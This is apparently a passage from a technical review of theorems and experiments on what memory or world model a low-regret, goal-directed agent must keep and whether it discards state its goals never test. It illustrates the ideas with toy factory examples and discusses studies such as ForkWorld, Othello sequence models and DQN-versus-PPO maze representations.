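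The observer now has a list of predictions but no rule for updating them. To recover such a rule, Nayebi assumes that a finite set of core tests summarises the history, and that a fixed matrix for each action and observation updates the tests' probabilities. The observer can then estimate the matrices from the robot's bets, but the guarantee on these estimates holds only if the average regret is very low. With five core tests, five actions and ten observations, it must be below about 0.0001, even in the convenient case where each of five reference histories makes a different core test certain and the others impossible.

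An agent's memory must also track lasting conditions. Suppose the factory sometimes switches to a supplier whose valves click when they fail to lock. The right bet after a click then depends on the supplier, and the limit of 2δ̄/c applies to how often the robot's memory can confuse the two suppliers. Nayebi compares variables that track such conditions to moods, which influence many decisions at once, but he does not claim that an agent with these variables feels anything.

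### When nobody tells the agent which environment it is in

In Richens and Everitt's theorem about distribution shifts, the agent receives a description of each shift. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that knows its goal and sees the current state, but not which of several environments, or "domains", it is in. The domain stays fixed for a whole episode, so the agent has to work it out from experience and remember it.

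Their main theorem concerns a bottleneck, which is a state that every near-optimal policy probably reaches in two domains but where the good actions in one domain are all bad in the other. Let ρ be the minimum probability of reaching it, g the value lost by a bad action there, and D the discount on rewards that far into the future. If the agent's expected discounted reward is within ε of the best possible in every domain, its memory at the bottleneck must satisfy

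distance between the two memory distributions ≥ 1 − 2ε/(ρDg)

when it arrives at the same time in both domains. The distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they never overlap.

For example, suppose two factories differ only in whether raising a lever opens or closes a drain. The robot reaches the lever with probability at least 0.9, D is 0.95, and choosing the wrong direction reduces the reward by 0.5. If the robot's reward is within ε = 0.05 of the best possible in both factories, the distance is at least 0.77. Someone reading its memory at the lever could then tell two equally likely factories apart at least 88% of the time. The guarantee disappears when ε reaches 0.21.

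The reasoning resembles Nayebi's. A near-optimal robot must usually raise the lever in one factory and usually lower it in the other. It chooses using only its memory and its goal. The goal is the same in both factories, so its memory must usually differ between them.

#### ForkWorld

Yamin and colleagues tested these ideas in ForkWorld, a small grid with a corridor that leads to a fork. The agent's goal is the end of either the upper or the lower arm. In half of the episodes, the actions "up" and "down" are swapped, and most of the agents aren't told when. The researchers trained each type of agent eight times. They then checked whether a simple classifier could detect the swap from the agent's internal state at the fork, and whether a small network could predict the next position from that state and the agent's action.

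| Agent | Success rate | Domain identified on later visits to the fork | Error in predicting the next position at the fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Sees its last three observations and two actions | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| Recurrent network, sees positions | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.17 |
| Recurrent network, sees positions and actions | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Told the domain, no memory | 1.00 | – | 0.00 |
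| Told the domain, recurrent network | 0.78 | – | 0.00 |

The agent without memory always chooses the same action at the fork for a given goal, so it can't succeed in more than half of the episodes. One that chose partly at random could do somewhat better, because its position after a move is some evidence about the domain. The agent without memory did much worse than half because it often hesitated at the fork until time ran out. Yamin and colleagues' theorem implies only that such an agent can't be near-optimal, although they say it predicts this result. The recurrent networks' failures probably come from training, since a recurrent network that was told the domain did no better.

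On the first visit to the fork, the classifier was at chance for all four agents that weren't told the domain, because nothing in the corridor shows whether the actions are swapped. An optimal agent passes the fork only once, so this first visit is the bottleneck to which the theorem applies. The theorem compares the agent with one that already acts correctly for the domain. An agent that has to guess will choose wrongly at least half the time in one of the two domains, which violates the theorem's condition. ForkWorld therefore shows that agents with memory retain the evidence once they have found it, but it doesn't test the inequality.

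Nayebi's definition of regret avoids this difficulty because it compares the agent's bet with the best bet given the same history. An agent should assign probability 1/2 to "pressing up moves me up" when it first arrives at the fork, so neither bet has any regret. His theorem requires the agent's memory to distinguish histories only once they contain evidence that leads to different predictions.

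Yamin and colleagues also prove that an agent's memory can contain a model of the transitions. They assume that the memory is enough to estimate the values of certain probe goals to within an error e in every domain and after every possible history. Each probe goal's value is the expected result of a one-step prediction. If the probes approximate all the predictions of interest to within a further error e′, an observer can decode the transition probabilities from memory with an error of at most 2(e + e′) on those predictions. Like Letcher and colleagues' results, this one assumes accurate value estimates, not just good performance. That assumption can't hold with a small e on the first visit to the fork, because the agent's history is the same in both domains but its actions have opposite effects.

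This affects how to read the last column of the table. A perfect agent that had to guess would choose correctly at first in half of the episodes and come back to choose again in the rest, so it would make three choices at the fork for every two episodes. The results of the two first choices are unpredictable, so a predictor would get one of them wrong on average, for an error of 1/3. The most successful agent that wasn't told the domain has almost exactly this error. The recurrent networks have lower errors, probably because they passed through the fork more often after learning the domain, so their figures aren't evidence of a better model.

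## Do the bounds predict that an agent will discard state its goals never test?

The bounds allow an agent to discard state that its goals never test, but they don't predict that it will. Every bound so far sets a minimum on the facts that a sufficiently competent agent's policy or memory must fix. To predict that the agent discards everything else, we would need a reason why it keeps no more than that minimum. Suppose a robot meets some regret limit, and someone then gives it a notebook in which it records the colour of every lamp it passes but which it never consults. Its choices stay the same, so its regret does too, and it still satisfies the assumptions of every theorem.

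### A theorem with nothing to discard

Theorem 1 of Richens and colleagues does not even allow an agent to discard part of the state. A sub-goal can be any set of states and actions, so if the lamp's colour is part of the state, some goals are about the lamp. The agent must do well on the diagnostic goals for every transition, including those in which only the colour changes, so no feature of the state is irrelevant to its goals. When Richens and colleagues say that a weaker agent may have a sparse model, they mean that it can miss rare transitions, not that it can ignore part of the world.

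To study discarding, we have to remove some goals. Suppose each state has two parts, (X, Y), and we keep only the goals that depend on X and the robot's actions. With ten values of X, two values of Y and five actions, this cuts the number of sets a sub-goal can specify from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2⁵⁰. How much the remaining goals reveal about Y depends on whether Y ever affects X.

### A lamp that affects nothing

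Suppose X describes the valves and tools, and Y is the colour of a lamp, green or blue. The lamp has no effect on anything else, so

P(x', y' | x, y, a) = P(x' | x, a) × R(y' | y).

Now take two factories with the same P(x'|x,a). At each step, the lamp changes colour with probability 0.01 in one and 0.99 in the other. A robot that ignores the lamp and otherwise acts optimally has zero regret in both factories, on every goal about X and at every depth. Its choices are the same in both, so an observer must give the same estimate of the lamp's probability of changing colour, and that estimate is wrong by at least 0.49 in one of them. As the two probabilities approach 0 and 1, this minimum error approaches 1/2, and an observer could guarantee an error of at most 1/2 by always answering 0.5. No error bound for the lamp's dynamics can therefore be lower than 1/2, however small δ is and however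 large n is.

The observer can still recover the valves' transition probabilities, P(x'|x,a), to within the error in Theorem 1, because X is a controlled Markov process in its own right.

A particular robot's mistakes may reveal something about the lamp. If the robot fails every job during which the lamp turns blue, and its regret is at most 0.1, the lamp can turn blue during at most a tenth of jobs. But a bound has to hold for every agent within the regret limit, including those that ignore the lamp.

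### A battery that affects the valves

Now let Y be the battery charge of the robot's press. The press seats a valve with probability 0.9 when the battery is charged and 0.5 when it is low. No order mentions the battery.

Suppose the robot can either fit one valve now or spin a wheel with 70 winning slots out of 100. It should fit the valve if the press is charged and spin the wheel if the press is low. Always fitting the valve would give a regret of 0.29 when the press was low, and always spinning the wheel would give a regret of 0.22 when it was charged. A robot whose regret is at most 0.2 must therefore respond to the charge, even though its goals are only about valves and wheels.

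Longer orders also test how the charge changes. Suppose each fitting leaves a charged press charged with probability b, and a low press stays low until the robot recharges it. One fitting from a charged press succeeds with probability 0.9 whatever b is. Two fittings without a break succeed with probability

0.9 × (0.9b + 0.5(1 − b)),

which does depend on b. The table compares a factory where b is 0.95 with one where it is 0.90. In each row, the robot can spin a wheel instead, with odds halfway between the two factories in relative terms. A robot that makes the same choice in both factories is wrong in one of them, and the last column gives its regret there.

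| Fittings without a break | Success if b = 0.95 | Success if b = 0.90 | Regret from confusing the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.792 | 0.774 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.511 | 0.441 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.235 | 0.157 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.049 | 0.019 | 0.38 |

A robot with a regret limit of 0.1 can confuse the two factories on orders for five valves but not on orders for ten. So goals about X can constrain the dynamics of Y, and deeper goals constrain them more tightly.

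The result changes if the robot may recharge between fittings. Its best policy is then to recharge whenever the press is low, and r fittings succeed with probability 0.9ʳ for any b. The robot still has to check the charge before each fitting, but we can no longer infer b from its choices. An agent's goals can require it to track a feature without requiring it to know how that feature changes.

### Which states can the agent merge?

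An agent discards a feature by merging states, which means treating states that differ only in that feature as one. The strictest standard rule for merging is bisimulation. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, give the definition for an environment with rewards. States s and t are bisimilar if, for every action a and every class C of bisimilar states,

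r(s,a) = r(t,a) and Σ P(s'|s,a) = Σ P(s'|t,a), summed over s' in C.

For the factory, we can replace the reward condition with the requirement that every goal treats the two states alike. To find the classes, we group states that have the same X, then split any group whose members have different chances of reaching some other group, and repeat until nothing more splits. The first round separates a charged press from a low press, because they seat the valve with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5. States that differ only in the colour of the lamp stay in the same group.

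The causal theorem of Richens and Everitt recovers only the ancestors of the utility, a limit closely related to bisimulation. If the utility depends on the valves, the battery is an ancestor and the lamp isn't. States that differ only in non-ancestors are bisimilar, but bisimulation can also merge values of an ancestor. For example, a valve's supplier code may affect whether it seats, but if twenty codes stand for two grades of valve, the robot can merge them into two groups.

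This rule is exact, so it is sensitive to tiny effects. Suppose the valve seats with probability 0.9 under green light and 0.899 under blue, and the colour doesn't change during a job. The two colours are then no longer bisimilar, but a robot with a regret limit of 0.1 can still ignore the colour on orders of the kind in the table until they reach about 190 fittings. An order that long succeeds about twice in a billion attempts. In theory, greater depth eventually makes almost every influence matter, though nobody would notice this mistake in practice.

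#### Looser rules

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a controlled Markov process with rewards. MDP homomorphism also merges states that become equivalent once we relabel the actions. In Halvagal and colleagues' example, a two-by-two grid has its goal in one corner, and the two corners next to it are mirror images of each other. Moving right from one has the same role as moving up from the other, so planning needs three states instead of four. But the agent still has to know which corner it is in to carry out the plan.

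A much looser rule merges states whenever they have the same best action. This matches the definition of goal-irrelevant state in the opening section, and which states it merges depends heavily on the set of goals. If the robot's only order is "fit a valve now", its best action is the same whether the press is charged or low, so it can ignore the battery. Adding an order for the wheel makes the battery relevant.

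Yamin and colleagues apply this rule to whole environments. They call two environments control-equivalent if every goal has the same near-optimal actions in every state. They also note that an agent may be able to merge environments that aren't equivalent if some action is good enough in both.

That possibility means we may not be able to tell which distinction an agent has dropped, even if we know that it keeps as little as its regret limit allows. Suppose the press and the hammer are good enough in factory A, the hammer and the wrench in B, and the wrench and the press in C. The robot can merge any two of these factories but not all three. It therefore needs two memory states instead of three, and any of the three possible pairs of factories could share a state.

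### What would turn permission into prediction

The most direct assumption to add is that the agent keeps nothing it doesn't need. Nayebi makes this assumption in a corollary about the memories of different agents. He gives each history a label for every test the agent may have to bet on: "success" if the test succeeds with probability at least 1/2 + γ, "failure" if that probability is at most 1/2 − γ, and "unclear" otherwise. A memory is minimal if any two histories with identical labels share a memory state.

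Nayebi then assumes that average regret tends to zero and that, whenever two histories have different labels, some test clearly succeeds after one and clearly fails after the other. Under these assumptions, an agent's memory differs between two histories exactly when their labels differ. Two agents that satisfy the assumptions must have the same memory states, except possibly for the states' names.

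For example, the pipe in the earlier water test stays dry with probability 0.9 after a firm click, 0.6 after a faint one and 0.2 after silence. With γ = 0.05, both clicks get the label "success", so a minimal memory has one state for clicks and one for silence. With γ = 0.3, the faint click becomes "unclear". The two clicks now have different labels, but the water test doesn't clearly succeed after one and fail after the other, so the corollary doesn't apply without a further test.

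In this result, low regret ensures only that the agent's memory keeps histories apart. The merging of histories follows from minimality, which Nayebi assumes. The robot with the notebook has no regret but isn't minimal. Its record of lamp colours can't be worked out from the memory of a robot without a notebook, so no renaming makes the two memories match. Nayebi relates his corollary to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the conjecture that learning leads different AI systems towards a shared model of reality. The corollary supports such convergence only among agents that also discard whatever their tests don't require.

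Wentworth needed a similar assumption to repair the good regulator theorem. Designers of learning systems also treat keeping necessary information and discarding the rest as separate requirements. For example, *Dual Goal Representations* (2025) requires the encoding of an agent's goal to contain enough information for optimal action. It also requires the encoding to leave out information that is irrelevant to reaching the goal, which would be redundant if it followed from the first requirement.

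#### Putting a price on information

Rate–distortion theory offers a less absolute assumption. It studies how much accuracy one loses by compressing information into a limited number of bits. *Deciding What to Model* (2022) applies it to an agent that is learning about its environment and has room for only R bits. Among all compressed versions of the environment that fit, the agent should use the one with the smallest expected distortion:

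D(R) = smallest expected distortion achievable with at most R bits.

The distortion measures the loss in whatever the agent cares about. Here it compares values, so a compressed model can be badly wrong about the environment and still have zero distortion if it is value equivalent to the true model.

Suppose a robot is about to enter a factory. Its battery is either good or bad, and a lamp is either steady or flashing. All four combinations are equally likely, so a full description takes two bits. Misjudging the battery lowers the robot's expected reward by 0.2, and misjudging the lamp doesn't affect it. With no information, the robot misjudges the battery half the time, so the distortion is 0.1. With half a bit and the best possible compression, it misjudges the battery 11% of the time, and the distortion is 0.022. One bit removes the distortion if the robot uses the whole bit to encode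 the battery.

A robot with a capacity of exactly one bit must therefore forget the lamp to do as well as possible. With two bits, it can remember the lamp or forget it, and the distortion is zero either way. So limited memory predicts discarding only when the agent doesn't have enough memory to store the untested state too.

One can also fix the distortion and minimise the number of bits. The minimum for zero distortion is one bit, so this version predicts that the robot forgets the lamp however much memory it has. But this version needs a set tolerance for distortion, which in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (2023) is a free parameter that the agent's designer uses to trade information against accuracy. A regret bound limits distortion but does not penalise the agent for storing extra bits.

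Under either version, an agent with more kinds of goals needs more bits. If the robot also receives orders about the lamp, it needs both bits to avoid distortion. This agrees with Grimm and colleagues' result that adding policies or functions can shrink the set of value-equivalent models but never enlarge it.

### Evidence from trained systems

Different results would count against each of these predictions.

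| Prediction | Assumption behind it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps what its goals test | Low regret on those goals | A low-regret agent that acts alike with a charged and a low press |
| The agent drops what its goals never test | Minimality | A low-regret agent whose memory still records the lamp's colour |
| As memory shrinks, untested features go first | A binding limit on memory, used well | A small network that forgets the battery but remembers the lamp |
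| Agents with more kinds of goal keep more | Minimality or a binding limit | Equal retention after training on narrow and broad goals |

The evidence in the first row would contradict a theorem, so it would mean that the agent or its environment violated one of the theorem's assumptions. The other three predictions are empirical. Lu and colleagues remark in their introduction that agents often succeed with a completely wrong model of irrelevant dynamics, but this is not one of their findings.

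#### Is velocity irrelevant to an agent that cares about position?

In Letcher and colleagues' Reacher experiment, simulated arms were trained on four goals about fingertip position, yet their Q-values also contained an accurate model of velocity. This seems at first to be evidence against discarding, since none of the rewards included velocity.

But velocity determines where the fingertip goes next, so an agent that ignored it would overshoot its targets. Joint angles matter too, because two different bends of the elbow can put the fingertip at the same point, and the same movement would then shift it differently in each. In MountainCar, speed determines whether the car gets up the hill, and the slope at the car's position affects its speed. Like the battery and unlike the lamp, all of these variables affect the ones in the goals. Letcher and colleagues' hypothesis also covers only variables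 that do this. Their results are evidence that agents keep what they need for control, including features nobody rewards directly.

A real test would add to Reacher a lamp whose colour matters to none of the goals. P-learning, which extracts a model from Q-values, couldn't show whether the agent had discarded the colour. Next states that differ only in colour have the same value for every goal, so P-learning would keep whatever split of probability between them it started with, even if the network still represented the colour in activations that don't affect its values. Every procedure that infers a model from choices has the same limitation. Researchers have to examine an agent's internals to find out whether it has kept information that makes no difference to its behaviour.

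#### A dimension nobody needs

Agents can also lack knowledge of a feature because they never collected data on it. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) describes a four-room maze with an extra vertical axis. The agent can move freely along this axis, but its start and goal are always on the ground floor, so it never needs to leave. After 300,000 steps, an agent trained to reach a single goal had visited about 40% of the maze's 1,331 cells. A comparison agent that earned a bonus for novelty had visited about 65%.

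The paper's conclusion that the goal-directed agent avoids irrelevant dimensions seems too strong. The total suggests that the maze has eleven floors of 121 cells each. If so, the 40% that the agent explored is about 530 cells, at least 410 of them above the ground floor, which means it explored at least a third of the space it didn't need. The experiment also recorded where the agents went, not what their networks retained, so it bears on discarding only indirectly, by showing what data an agent has to learn from.

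#### Sequence models

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring what trained networks merge. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, they trained networks to predict the next item in a sequence. In their simplest task, a token moves along a line of five positions. At each step it goes left, goes right or stays, and every legal move is equally likely. Two sequences that end at the same position have the same probabilities for all later moves, so the path the token took to get there, like the lamp, is irrelevant to everything the network was trained to predict.

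To test a trained network, Vafa and colleagues gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network further on a few examples, and looked at its predictions for new sequences. They repeated this with many random labellings. If the network has merged equivalent histories, its predictions should match for any two sequences that end at the same position, and if it distinguishes positions, they should often differ for sequences that end at different ones. They scored both properties on scales where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They ran the same test on the board game Othello, where the state is the arrangement of discs.

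| Network | Treats equal positions alike (line): untrained → trained | Treats different boards differently (Othello): untrained → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM (a recurrent network with gated memory) | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

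Training on next moves made every network treat equivalent histories on the line more alike, as expected if learning discards what prediction doesn't need. But no network scored close to 1. In all five, the irrelevant path still affected what the network learned next, which is evidence against full minimality.

The Othello column shows undesirable merging, since every network distinguished different boards less well after training. Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks group boards with the same legal next moves, so they compared pairs of different boards that share their legal moves with pairs that don't. Every network made more similar predictions for the pairs that share legal moves, and the difference was statistically significant. When the researchers trained a network to draw the whole board, it often drew a wrong board with exactly the right legal moves.

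These differences between boards matter to the goal. On the line, positions 2 and 3 have the same legal moves, but two consecutive steps left are legal only from position 3. A network that had completely merged the two positions couldn't predict sequences well, so the merging in these tests must be partial, or the distinction must survive somewhere that the further training doesn't use. A transformer can also recover the distinction by rereading the whole sequence at every step, so it doesn't need to carry the position forward.

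Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and report recovering the full board layout from them with up to 99% accuracy, using an unsupervised method. This needn't contradict Vafa and colleagues, who point out that several descriptions of the state may be readable from a network's activations when the network relies on only one of them. Minimality, as Nayebi defines it, concerns what information is present in a network, whether or not it guides how the network generalises, so Yuan and Søgaard's kind of measurement is the more relevant one. But the board matters for future moves, so finding it in a network doesn't show whether the network discards irrelevant state.

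In Vafa and colleagues' experiment on planetary orbits, the training task barely tests one variable, the planet's mass. A transformer predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, but after further training on gravitational forces, its force predictions followed a different and nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. A planet's path around the sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, while the force on it is proportional to that mass, so the network could predict orbits well without inferring masses. This can explain only part of the failure, because the path does depend on the planet's distance from the sun, and three of the five formulas left distance out.

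#### Same competence, different merging

The bounds depend only on the agent's performance and its goals, so if they predicted what agents discard, two agents that solved the same task equally well would have to merge the same states. Halvagal and colleagues trained two networks to navigate a maze with six two-way choices, based on one other researchers had built for mice. One network used DQN, which learns Q-values, and the other used PPO, which adjusts the policy directly. The networks had the same design except for their output layers, and both learned to solve the maze.

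The researchers then compared the networks' activations for every pair of states. The DQN network represented states similarly if they were equivalent under an MDP homomorphism, but not if they merely shared a best action. The PPO network did the opposite. The two kinds of pair overlap too little to explain this. Of all pairs, 2.4% are homomorphic and 30% share a best action, and only 5% of those that share a best action are also homomorphic.

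DQN also learns from stored experience, while PPO uses only fresh experience. To separate the effect of stored experience from that of the learning objective, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third network that learned values from fresh experience. It merged states as DQN did, so the objective seems to be responsible. In both DQN and PPO, the characteristic pattern appeared before performance peaked.

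The "merged" states have similar activations, not identical ones, so a probe might still tell them apart. Halvagal and colleagues also acknowledge that states with similar values happen to be the homomorphic ones in this maze, so the DQN network may be grouping states by value rather than by structure. The two networks differ under either reading, so competence still doesn't determine merging.

Which states a network merges can affect what it learns next. On three Atari games with mirror symmetry, prior training on another game mostly helped DQN, while PPO usually gained nothing or got worse. DQN gained most when it moved from SpaceInvaders to Breakout, where the symmetry has the same direction, but transfer failed from SpaceInvaders to Pong, where the direction changes. These comparisons used three training runs each and don't show that the merging caused the difference.

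Merging can vary even within one trained system. Halvagal and colleagues gave a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a text version of the maze. When they drew the maze as a tree of characters, the model represented homomorphic states as more alike than other states at the same depth. When they listed the same connections line by line, this extra similarity disappeared. In both formats, the model represented states that shared a best action as similar.

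Halvagal and colleagues varied the learning method and the prompt but gave every agent in the maze a single goal. PPO can therefore group states by their best action without performing worse. If an agent had many goals, far fewer states would share a best action for every goal, so a minimal agent would have to distinguish more of them. To test this, researchers could put a lamp in a maze and train identical networks on narrow and broad sets of goals, with only the broad set including goals that involve the lamp. They could then probe both networks for the lamp's colour. They would need an untrained network as a baseline, since the colour is part of the input and random weights may preserve it. Repeating the comparison with smaller and smaller networks would show whether a network discards the colour only when it is too small to keep it.
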